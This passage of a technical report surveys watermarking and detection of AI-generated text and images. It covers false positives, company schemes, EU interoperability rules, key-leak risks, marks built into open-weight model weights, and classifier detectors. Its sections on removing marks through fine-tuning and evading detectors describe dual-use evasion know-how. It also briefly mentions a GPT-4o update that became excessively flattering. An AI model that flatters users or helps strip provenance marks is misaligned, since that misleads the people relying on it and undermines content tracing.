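These problems mostly don't affect images, audio and video, because their detectors can check a payload. For example, a detector might report a match when at least 51 of a payload's 64 bits are as expected. If each bit read from an unmarked picture is as random as a coin toss, the detector will falsely flag less than one unmarked picture in a million. Fifty such detectors would together flag about 0.005% of unmarked pictures.

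*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) uses one in a million as its standard for this kind of test, but that figure comes from the coin-toss assumption. To show by experiment alone that the false match rate is below even one in a thousand, a tester would need 3,688 independent unmarked files with no false matches. The assumption also fails for some keys. In Dao and colleagues' tests of an image watermark called Stable Signature, up to 12% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5% when the target was 1%. So for images, having many keys is mainly a practical nuisance, because somebody has to run all the detectors.

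### Who uses which watermark

Google's SynthID is the most widely shared watermark for images and audio. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, the voice company ElevenLabs, the South Korean internet company Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. OpenAI extended its use of SynthID from images to audio at the end of July. It also let other companies, such as platforms, build its checker into their own systems.

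Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also marks content from its own tools, and its detector combines signed metadata with invisible watermarks.

Providers have no shared system for watermarking text. Google published the code for its text watermark (InfoQ, 2026), so anyone can use the method with their own key. Anthropic did so for the watermark it announced on 14 August. The watermark first covered only new Claude models, but by early December Anthropic had extended it to models as far back as Claude Opus 3.

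OpenAI adopted Google's watermark for images and audio but chose its own, textGrain, for text. Rijo reports that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives, including SynthID-Text, in OpenAI's comparisons, though OpenAI published no figures. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

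The largest chatbot companies therefore have at least three text keys and two methods between them. With three keys, a newspaper that had access to every detector would have a total false positive rate of about 3%, which it could reduce to 1% by requiring about a third more text. The main obstacle at present is getting access to all three detectors.

### Do SynthID's partners share a key?

For text, Google and Anthropic share a method but not a key. It is less clear whether companies share keys for images and audio. OpenAI's checker can tell OpenAI's own SynthID marks from those of other companies, so the marks must differ in some way. EBU Spotlight reported in September that Google's and OpenAI's checkers each recognise only their own company's content. However, Rijo's report on Google's public SynthID Detector, mentioned in the section on generation logs, said the detector covers four companies.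 If so, Google can read at least some of its partners' marks.

Each partner could have its own key, or all partners could share one system whose payload identifies the company. Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID's payload lets Google serve different models, users and deployment settings, which makes the payload design plausible. Google also offers partners a separate version, SynthID-O. Neither Massin's list of partners nor OpenAI's announcement shows which design is in use.

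The choice of design hardly affects false positives for images, which are rare either way. It does affect convenience, because one detector could read every partner's payload, and it determines how far the damage spreads if somebody steals the secret.

### Testing the detectors that companies built

California's rules on AI transparency took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's, and apply to services with at least a million monthly users. Indicator and WITNESS chose the thirteen companies in their August search because all of them passed that threshold, according to traffic estimates from Semrush or Similarweb. They were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral; the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia; the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno; and TikTok. Indicator left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

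The researchers ran 243 tests. Six companies had a dedicated public detector, but only one of these detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

A company's detector should find that company's own images most easily, so these results are poor. They date from the month the rules began, though, and the tools may be better now.

Independent checks found similar problems. EBU Spotlight describes a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. EBU Spotlight also found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

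The tools also differ in what they accept. In September, OpenAI's accepted images and audio but not video. Meta's limited videos to 50 MB, and TikTok's limited images to 20 MB. A journalist with a 60 MB video of the flooded street could have checked it with Google and TikTok but not with Meta or OpenAI. Even four negative results would not have shown whether the video came from one of the seven companies without a detector.

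### The EU's interoperability rule

The EU Code of Practice tries to spare people from running every provider's detector in turn, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) puts it. Signed metadata already has a common standard. For watermarks, Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

- a common query interface, which passes a submitted item to the relevant providers' detectors and returns the results in a form that any checking tool can interpret;
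- a public signpost, a mark in the content that anyone can read and that names the detector to use;
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join;
- another solution that achieves comparable results.

The work each solution requires depends on the number of providers. Suppose a platform checks a million posts a day, AI made 30% of them, and every AI post carries a watermark from a participating provider.

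| Solution | Detector runs per day with 3 providers | Detector runs per day with 50 providers |
|---|---|---|
| Common query interface without signposts | 3 million | 50 million |
| Public signpost | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Shared detector, one common watermark | 1 million | 1 million |
| Shared detector that holds every provider's key | 3 million | 50 million |

The common query interface suits a market with a few providers, which can agree on a format quickly and keep their keys and methods to themselves. With fifty providers, the interface saves the user from visiting fifty web pages, but all fifty detectors still have to run. It could also increase false accusations by making it easy to run them all on a text without adjusting their cut-offs. Under the Code, signatories that choose the interface are to avoid unnecessary traffic by reading a signpost where one exists.

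Checking content with fifty providers' detectors could also mean paying fifty separate fees. The Code lets a provider with fewer than a million monthly users charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some others are guaranteed free access, but social media platforms are not.

Signposts suit a market with many providers, because the platform reads one public mark and then runs only the detector identified by that mark. The second draft required a publicly readable watermark on images, audio and video, but the final version, as Freshfields notes, made it one option among several.

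A signpost that anyone can read is probably also easy to copy. A fake signpost on a real photograph would do little harm as long as people wait for the named detector's result, because that detector would find no watermark. A missing signpost is worse, because the platform would have to run every detector or give up.

Signposts are much harder to fit into text. A signpost and a watermark would have to share the same words, and if each took half, the watermark would need about 90 words of text instead of 45. The signpost would also need enough words to identify one provider among fifty. For short text, this would remove much of the saving from running a single detector.

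Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, studied a similar division of words. A provider may want its watermark to show both whether its model generated a text and which user generated it. Existing schemes give each user a key, test the text against all the keys and take the highest score, so unmarked text is more likely to match a key by chance as the number of users grows. Fu and Russell use some of the words for one mark shared by all users and the rest to identify the user. The detector checks the shared mark first, so adding users no longer adds false positives.

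Providers could use the same design with companies in place of users. A shared detector would first test for a common mark showing that AI made the text, then identify which company's model produced it. The false positive rate of the first test would stay the same however many companies joined. Fewer words would still be available for the common mark, but that loss would not grow with the number of companies.

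A shared detector suits a market with a few dominant companies and many small ones, because the small ones could join it instead of building their own. But competitors would have to agree on a method, and the largest chatbot companies have already chosen two different methods for text. Under the Code, any shared detector should protect participants' confidential technical information and work with other detection systems.

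None of the four solutions makes a text detector public. Signatories may limit access to text detection to verified experts until the methods become more reliable, so most readers would gain no way to check text on 2 February. The rule also doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed or to people who run models at home.

### The risks of one shared system

A company that steals or guesses another company's key could put the other company's watermark on a real photograph or a human-written article. If each company has its own key, a thief with one key can forge only that company's mark. A study published by the European Commission (2026) counts how hard a text watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability.

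If fifty companies share one key and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the key has about a 39% chance of leaking that year. A leak makes every company's watermark forgeable. If each company has its own key, the chance that at least one key leaks is still about 39%, but on average only 1% of the keys leak.

Giving fewer people the key reduces the risk. One company could hold it and add watermarks for the others. This would bring the chance of a leak back to 1% a year, although a leak would still affect everyone. Gowal and colleagues mention the option of giving trusted customers only the encoder. That protects the decoder, but a thief who obtained the encoder could still put the watermark on any picture.

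A leaked key also weakens the evidence that watermarks provide about older content. A provider can switch to a new key for new content, but it still needs the old key to recognise what it has already marked. After a leak, a watermark that matches the old key could have been added by either the provider or a forger. If a single key covered everything with Google's watermark, leaking it would weaken the evidence for more than 180 billion images and videos.

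Separate keys do not protect against a weakness in the method itself. In the earlier estimate, OpenAI makes 60% of AI images and Google 20%, and both use SynthID. An attack that reliably removed SynthID marks would therefore threaten the watermarks on 80% of AI images, even if the two companies' keys are unrelated. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. Meta's Content Seal would probably survive an attack designed for SynthID, so using several methods limits the damage but requires running more detectors.

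Small companies may still be safer with a shared system. Attackers can practise on a public detector, and defending it takes skilled staff and query limits. Google can probably provide these more easily than a company with ten employees, whose own watermark might have a weakness that nobody has looked for.

A shared system also gives whoever runs it control over who can check content and on what terms. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reports that in May Google closed a checking page that required no registration and moved the check into its own products, where users need a Google account. Anyone who wanted to check a picture for Google's SynthID watermark could not go to another provider. If most companies used SynthID and only Google could read it, Google could change those terms for most AI images at once.

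The Code would prevent some of this for a shared detector run by signatories, because the group must stay open to new members, including small companies. It doesn't require an independent body to run the detector. For images, companies could avoid most of the dependence by keeping separate keys and adding a common public signpost, since each would control its own detector and a leaked key would affect only its owner.

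## Watermarks in models that anyone can download and run

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all add their text watermarks in the sampler, the program that picks each next token from the model's probabilities with the help of the provider's secret key. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can choose the sampler, and an ordinary one picks tokens at random using the model's probabilities, without a key. Engineers who host the weights themselves can also choose the sampler, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*.

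A developer could publish a watermarking sampler along with the model, but the key would have to come with it, and anyone who has the key can forge the mark. Users could also switch to another sampler. They could likewise skip image watermarks that are added to the finished picture, because the program that adds them is separate from the model.

The watermark therefore has to be in the weights, the trained parameters that people download, so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text. It also has to survive modification, because many people change a model before they use it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) calls this requirement durability and cites almost 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads.

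### Building a mark into the weights

One widely used method trains a model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. The developer applies an ordinary watermark, such as the red-green scheme, to the original model, which serves as the teacher. The developer then trains a copy of the model, the student, until its probabilities are close to the teacher's watermarked ones. The student then favours green words without a modified sampler, and the detector counts green words as it would for a hosted model. The training can take little compute. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report watermarking a model with 8 billion parameters in about four hours on four graphics cards.

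But the student model learns the pattern imperfectly and struggles with complicated patterns. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a red-green scheme in which the two preceding tokens determine the green list. The detector scored 0.54 at separating marked from unmarked text, where 0.5 is guessing. Imitation methods therefore usually rely on one preceding token or none, while SynthID-Text and textGrain use four. Using fewer preceding tokens helps the watermark survive editing, but makes a key more likely to produce too many false alarms.

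Other methods skip the training and change selected weights by amounts that only the developer knows. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a small random number to the score the model gives each token, which makes some tokens slightly more likely in every context and others slightly less likely. The detector adds up the secret numbers for each distinct token in a text. In human writing they roughly cancel out, while in marked text the total is clearly positive after about 300 tokens. Most open-weight models have no component that stores such numbers, so the developer has to add one, which makes the mark easy to spot.

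GaussMark, another method that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, adds random noise to a block of the model's existing weights. Its detector calculates whether moving the weights further in the direction of that noise would make the model more likely to produce the text.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change the model's final layer so that it favours different green lists in different contexts. Their detector compares the marked model with the original one, which the developer keeps private. For a text of T tokens, the score is

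(1/T) × Σ log(probability under the marked model / probability under the original)

If the marked model gives "grey" a probability of 30% and the original gives it 25%, the word adds log(1.2), or about 0.18, to the sum. A word whose probability drops from 25% to 20% subtracts about 0.22. The marked model produces words with raised probabilities more often than the original does, so its texts tend to have positive scores.

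This detector takes a lot of compute because it has to run a language model on every text. If fifty developers used the method, a platform that checks a million posts a day would need 50 million model runs a day. The typical score for unmarked text also differs between human writing and the output of other companies' models, so the developer has to set the cut-off from samples. That approach failed on Python code in the SynthID tests by Dao and colleagues.

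Many of the newest large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a way to train a preference for green words into a few secretly chosen experts. In one model, the researchers used three of 1,020 candidate experts. The detector runs the suspect text through the marked model to see where those experts would have been active, and looks for extra green words there. Across eight models, it found an average of 92.5% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers designed the method to trace stolen models, but it could also work for a model that a developer gives away, as long as the developer never publishes the unmarked version.

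For images, the developer can change the decoder, the last part of many image generators, which turns a compressed representation into pixels. Stable Signature, the image watermark that Dao and colleagues tested, fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture contains the same hidden string of bits. The detector checks how many bits match. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead steers the picture towards a watermark during generation and needs no retraining. The paper presents it as a complement to decoder changes, but a home user would have to choose to run the steering step.

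### What remains after ordinary customisation

People change open-weight models in four main ways. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, so a large model fits on a small machine. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least. Merging blends the weights of two models to combine their abilities. Fine-tuning trains the model further, for instance on mathematics or a company's own documents.

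Gloaguen and colleagues put several watermarks into Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and modified the model in each of these ways. After each change, they had it continue news articles in 100 passages of 200 tokens each, and counted how many the detector identified as watermarked at a 5% false positive rate.

| Change to the marked model | Imitation of a red-green teacher | GaussMark | Secret numbers (Christ and colleagues) |
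|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Each test used only 100 passages, so a figure near 50% could be off by about ten points. Even so, the marks clearly survive compression and mostly disappear after fine-tuning on general text. The merging test is harsher than common practice because people more often merge models that all descend from the same marked release.

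LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, weakened the mark less. After 2,500 steps, the detector still found the imitation mark in 52% of passages when the add-on was trained on web text, and in 99% when it was trained on mathematics. The 99% was measured on news text, and the mark was much weaker in mathematical writing. Scharff and colleagues measured the same effect at a stricter 1% false positive rate, and found that fine-tuning on German or mathematics cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the new subject, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions therefore loses most of the mark in those descriptions.

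Xue and colleagues traced the loss of the mark to the text used for fine-tuning. Ordinary text is full of red words, which a marked model has learned to use less often, and training on them pushes the model back towards its original word choices. When they fine-tuned a marked model on watermarked text instead, the mark stayed. Their method, OpenMark, therefore trains the model to resist that push. It also trains a small network alongside the model to choose which words to favour, so that the model can learn the pattern.

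In a test on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning the model on mathematics weakened the OpenMark watermark. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector identified 70% of watermarked texts after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for earlier methods. This is an improvement, but 5% is a loose standard. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenMark's detection rates were 43% and 17%, down from 92% before fine-tuning.

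Suppose that 30 of a platform's 1,000 posts come from home users of a model marked with OpenMark, and that the detector has a 1% false positive rate. It wrongly flags about 10 of the other 970 posts. If the users haven't modified the model, the detector also finds 28 of their 30 posts, so most of its flags are correct. If they have fine-tuned the model for 300 steps, it finds 13, and after 1,500 steps it finds 5, half as many as it flags by mistake. Allowing a 5% false positive rate would let the detector find 11 posts instead of 5 after 1,500 steps, but it would wrongly flag about 49.

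OpenStamp held up well in its developers' own tests of everyday changes. Quantisation had no visible effect. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers used to train a model to respond like a chatbot. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector then detected the watermark in every news passage but in only 70% of the answers to instructions. The 70% figure matters more for chatbot use. It is far better than the 9% for the imitation method and about the same as the 71% for Christ and colleagues' method.

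A separate team, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), got weaker results for OpenStamp in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They used texts of only 64 tokens and flagged a text if it was at least 100 times as likely under the marked model as under the original. Quantisation and 30% pruning left the detection rate at 86% to 95%. After 500 steps of LoRA training on web text, the rate fell from 95% to 29% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 12% for Mistral-7B.

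Part of that drop comes from the strict cut-off, at which the detector flagged none of 500 unmarked texts. After fine-tuning, its scores still separated marked from unmarked text well (0.975 and 0.930 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing), so a lower cut-off would have found more marked text. But a developer who receives a suspicious text usually doesn't know whether somebody fine-tuned the model, which makes it hard to know when to lower the cut-off.

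The newest methods work better but are not yet good enough to rely on. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, te Lintelo and colleagues could still detect 60% to 66% of texts with the mixture-of-experts watermark. Scharff and colleagues simulate merging during training, which raised detection after one common kind of merge by 25 percentage points on average. Gloaguen and colleagues found that longer training on watermarked text also helps. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on about 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 81% to 91% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 48% after the usual amount of watermark training. On web text the gain was smaller, from 47% to about 60%. Gloaguen and colleagues doubt that developers of large models would pay for so much extra training.

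The share of home-generated text that a detector finds depends on how people modify their models. Suppose, based loosely on OpenMark's results at a 1% false positive rate, that the detector finds 80% of texts from quantised models and 30% from fine-tuned or merged ones. If 70% of home output comes from models that have only been quantised, the detector finds 65% of home output. If that share is 30%, it finds 45%. Nobody can measure the real proportions directly, because no provider sees local use.

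Even these rates would not help much unless open-weight development were concentrated. If a few developers' models account for most open-weight use, as Interconnects suggests, someone checking a text needs only a few detectors, and telling the models apart should be easy. Xue and colleagues watermarked three models separately with OpenMark and ran each detector on texts from all three. Each detector found 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and flagged at most 1.3% of the others'.

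### People who want the mark gone

Someone who fine-tunes a model to answer questions about tax law stops when the answers are good enough, but someone trying to remove the watermark can keep going and choose the change that harms the writing least. Shekhar and colleagues found no such harm in their tests, where the fine-tuned models predicted ordinary text slightly better than the watermarked ones.

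Once one person removes the watermark from an open-weight model, they can share the cleaned copy, and others only have to download it. With a hosted model, each person who wants unmarked text has to remove the mark from every text. People already share copies of open-weight models with the safety features removed, and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Developers can probably do no more than that to prevent watermark removal.

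Christ and colleagues proved that nobody can remove their watermark without ruining the text, but their proof relies on two assumptions that favor the developer. The remover changes only the component that holds the secret numbers, and the remover's best guess at the original model is the marked one. Removing the mark then takes a much larger change to the model than adding it did, which damages the writing. In their experiments, reducing detection to 50% lowered the quality score to 0 out of 100.

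The fine-tuning results don't contradict the proof, which assumes that a person trying to remove the watermark has limited knowledge of good writing. A large collection of ordinary text provides more knowledge than the proof allows. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with this watermark on web text for 500 steps, detection fell to 24% and the text was no less fluent. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs some limit of this kind, because a person with enough knowledge could train an unmarked model from scratch.

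Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark, even in a hosted model, can withstand an attacker who can judge the quality of an output and make small changes that often preserve it. They expect both conditions to become easier to meet as models improve. They still see uses for weaker watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making misinformation more expensive to produce.

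A developer can make a watermark harder to remove by keeping the detector private, since people trying to remove it then can't check whether they have succeeded. However, readers can't check the text for the watermark either.

### Companies that host open-weight models

A third-party host controls the sampler, so it can watermark text without a mark in the model's weights, and its customers cannot switch to another sampler. Hosts can use the text-watermarking code that Google has published for Hugging Face's tools.

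The French company Mistral both releases open-weight models and runs models as a service. It began marking output on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's grace period ended, according to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. By default, Mistral marks everything in its chat app, Vibe, with a few exceptions such as source code and transcripts. *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company has signed the provider section of the EU Code of Practice and uses watermarks for text and synthetic speech and signed metadata for files. An outside supplier makes and marks the images in Mistral's products.

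Williams (2026) explains in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* that Mistral also marks the output of other developers' models that it hosts in Vibe. A Mistral watermark can therefore show which company ran the model but not necessarily which company developed it.

Mistral watermarks text from its chat app by default, but customers who call its models from their own software get no watermark unless they switch it on. Much of the traffic to hosts of open-weight models arrives this way, so a default limited to the chat app leaves out a large part of what hosts generate. The software that runs the model adds the watermark, so people who download Mistral's weights get unmarked text unless they add a watermark themselves. They could do this with watermarking software that Mistral published in the summer of 2026.

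Some image and video developers have also added watermarks outside the model itself. Google announced in 2025 that SynthID would mark videos from NVIDIA's open-weight Cosmos models when people generated them through NVIDIA's hosted preview. This arrangement does not cover videos that people generate by running the weights on their own computers. Black Forest Labs includes an invisible watermark in the reference code for its FLUX image models. The code adds the watermark after the model has generated the image, so it marks images only for people who use that code and leave the step in.

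In the first section's hypothetical market, 60 images come from closed models, 30 from hosts and 10 from home users. If the closed providers and the hosts all add a mark, up to 90 images carry one. A mark built into the weights that survived half of all home use would add only 5 more. In this market, persuading hosts to turn marking on by default would therefore add about six times as many marked images as building marks into the models they run.

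When hosts add their own watermarks, forty hosts of the same model may use forty different keys. A watermark built into the model's weights would need only one detector for all the hosts, and it would also mark output from customers who left the host's watermark off.

### Unmarked models stay in circulation

A provider can add a watermark to a model it has already released, as Anthropic did with older Claude models. Developers cannot do this with open-weight models because they cannot change the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues make this comparison for safety problems. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way.

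If every open-weight model released from January 2027 carried a mark that nothing could remove, the marked share of home use would rise only as fast as people switched to new models. On OpenRouter, a leading model version typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. If home users switched at that pace, unmarked models would still account for about 5% of home use after a year (0.5 raised to the power 52/12). But home users may well switch more slowly, because a downloaded model costs nothing to keep. If half of the remaining users switched each year, half of home use would still be unmarked at the end of 2027 and a quarter at the end of 2028.

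People who want unmarked output would not switch. Suppose they produce 1 of the 10 home images in the hypothetical market, and the users behind the other 9 switch at the faster pace. After a year, between 8 and 9 of the 10 images carry a mark, and the unmarked ones include the image an investigator most wants to trace.

People who stay with an old model miss the improvements in newer ones. That matters little for fake reviews and scam emails but probably more for video, where an old model's mistakes may be easier to see. People can also keep fine-tuning old models, and versions derived from an unmarked model won't inherit a watermark.

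Developers cannot easily watermark a popular model after its release by publishing a new version. OpenStamp's security depends on keeping the original weights private, because anyone who has both the original and marked weights can subtract one from the other and find the mark. Bakshi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit models whose original weights are already public. They have published marked versions of four popular open-weight models to encourage developers to adopt the method, but those can only serve as demonstrations. A developer who wants this protection has to add the mark before the first release.

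## Detectors that need no help from providers, and how they cope with many models

Pattern detectors look for signs of AI in the text or picture itself, which is the only evidence available when someone runs an unmarked model at home. The number of suppliers does not seem to affect these detectors, because no supplier has to add a mark or keep a log, and one run covers every supplier, so a platform that checks a million posts a day needs a million runs whether the posts come from three providers or fifty.

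A detector has to learn what AI content looks like, usually from examples of particular models' output. It may miss the output of a new model that writes or draws differently.

### How pattern detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on labeled human and AI texts to tell the two apart. The two sets have to match in topic and length. If the human texts were restaurant reviews and the AI texts were essays, the network would learn to tell reviews from essays. To avoid this, Pangram, a detection company, prompts models to write a close counterpart of each human text and trains its classifier on the pairs, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Pangram concentrates the training on human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-generated.

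Statistical tests need no labelled examples. They run the text through a language model and record the probability that the model gives each token. The simplest test averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

(1/T) × Σ log(probability of each token)

If the model gave every token in a text a 40% probability, the score would be −0.92, and at 20% it would be −1.61. AI text tends to score higher, because a model mostly picks words that models rate as likely. But a famous human text also scores high if the model saw it in training.

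DetectGPT, another test, makes small changes to the text and scores how probable each altered version is. These changes usually make a model's own text less probable, while human text may become more or less probable. A third kind of test uses two language models to compare how surprising the text is with how surprising a model's own choices would be at the same points. This corrects for unusual subjects, on which even AI text contains improbable words.

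Anyone can also ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, and critics mocked the magazine as naive. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue that Granta was only a few months too early. They gave 72 models the same prompt, which asked them to quote evidence before giving a verdict. GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

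### Text from models the detector has not seen

A University of Chicago audit shows how badly an old detector can do on text from new models. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write a counterpart to each. They then ran three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The ranges below cover all six genres and, for missed AI text, all four models.

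| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

The commercial detectors did far better, probably because their developers keep retraining them on new models. The test also favored them, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector in each genre using the same passages on which they measured the errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's cut-off was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and almost exactly 1 for novels. A platform that applied one cut-off to everything might get worse results, though Pangram also did well on medium and long passages when the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance.

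GPTZero objects that the auditors read the wrong field in its software's output, and reports that its own rerun gave 99.5% accuracy for itself and 99.1% for Pangram. Vendors generally report near-perfect figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI text and GPTZero's claim of 99.76% average accuracy with 0.08% false positives.

Tests by other researchers support high accuracy figures for unedited AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on text from three recent models and 200 human texts. But with only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

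Desai and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 9,687 human-written documents in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted as a detector, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. On 200 stories published after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. One co-author works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, but the Chicago audit also found low error rates for Pangram.

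Detectors are less accurate when people and AI write together. Some benchmarks count any human text that a model has polished as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. The best closed models labelled 77% to 81% of such texts correctly. Whether a lightly polished text should count as AI writing is partly a matter of definition. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

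Detectors also disagree more on ordinary published text than the benchmarks suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two main commercial tools on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero called 108 of the 500 "AI" articles human and flagged 10 of the 500 "human" ones. The tools therefore disagreed on about one article in eight, and at least one of them was wrong each time, though nobody knows which. Both companies have since updated their detectors.

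### Images from unseen generators

Image detectors have had more trouble with new models. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) tested a detector that other researchers had trained on GenImage, a collection of images from eight generators. It was 99.0% accurate on new images from the generators in its training data, but 81.8% accurate on images from 21 others. An older detector, trained on a single generator, was 51.3% accurate on those 21, about the same as guessing.

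Park and Owens suspected that earlier training sets had images from too few generators. They wrote software to download text-to-image models from Hugging Face and generated about 400 images with each of 4,763 models. After adding other open models and commercial services, they had 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. Their best detector scored 89.2% on 21 generators that were not in its training data, including versions of Midjourney, DALL-E, FLUX and Google's Imagen.

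They also varied the number of generators while keeping the number of images at 100,000. Accuracy rose steadily from 3 generators to about 1,000, then began to flatten out. In another test, training on 1,000 randomly chosen generators gave a better detector than training on the 10 most downloaded ones at every training-set size. The extra variety seemed to help most with setting the cut-off between real and AI-generated images.

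Variety in design mattered as much as the number of models. Most of the downloaded models were closely related, and many were variations on Stable Diffusion. A detector trained on a smaller set of hand-picked generators with different designs did about as well on commercial images, using less than half as many training images. A market with thousands of variations on one open-weight model is therefore easier for a detector to handle than the number of models suggests, and may be easier than a market with twenty unrelated designs.

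Anyone building a detector can download an open-weight model and generate as many training images as they like, without asking the developer. They can't do this with a modified version that its creator never shares.

At 89.2% accuracy, the detector misclassifies about one image in nine. Park and Owens consider this error rate too high for many critical uses and do not want people to directly deploy classifiers trained on their data. The generators they tested are at least two years old and do not include today's leading image models.

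### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can hide a model's style as well as erase a watermark. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and chatbots for passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. When they only prompted the chatbots, Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages and GPTZero flagged 91%. After they fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, Pangram flagged 3% of the resulting passages and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector flagged any of the human passages.

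Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, but preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of typical AI habits, such as frequent clichés, which had put readers off and revealed that the text was AI-generated.

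The detectors were those available in 2025, and developers could train newer ones on fine-tuned output. That would be slow if each user privately fine-tunes a model on different books. Most people who want fake reviews or an essay won't fine-tune a model, but someone who plans to publish AI novels under a human name might well do so.

The researchers in this experiment paid OpenAI to fine-tune its closed model, so OpenAI ran the resulting versions and could have watermarked their output. When people fine-tune an open-weight model at home, no provider runs the model or can watermark its output.

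### The best any detector can do

A better detector might have caught the fine-tuned passages, but the more AI and human text overlap, the less accurate any detector can be.

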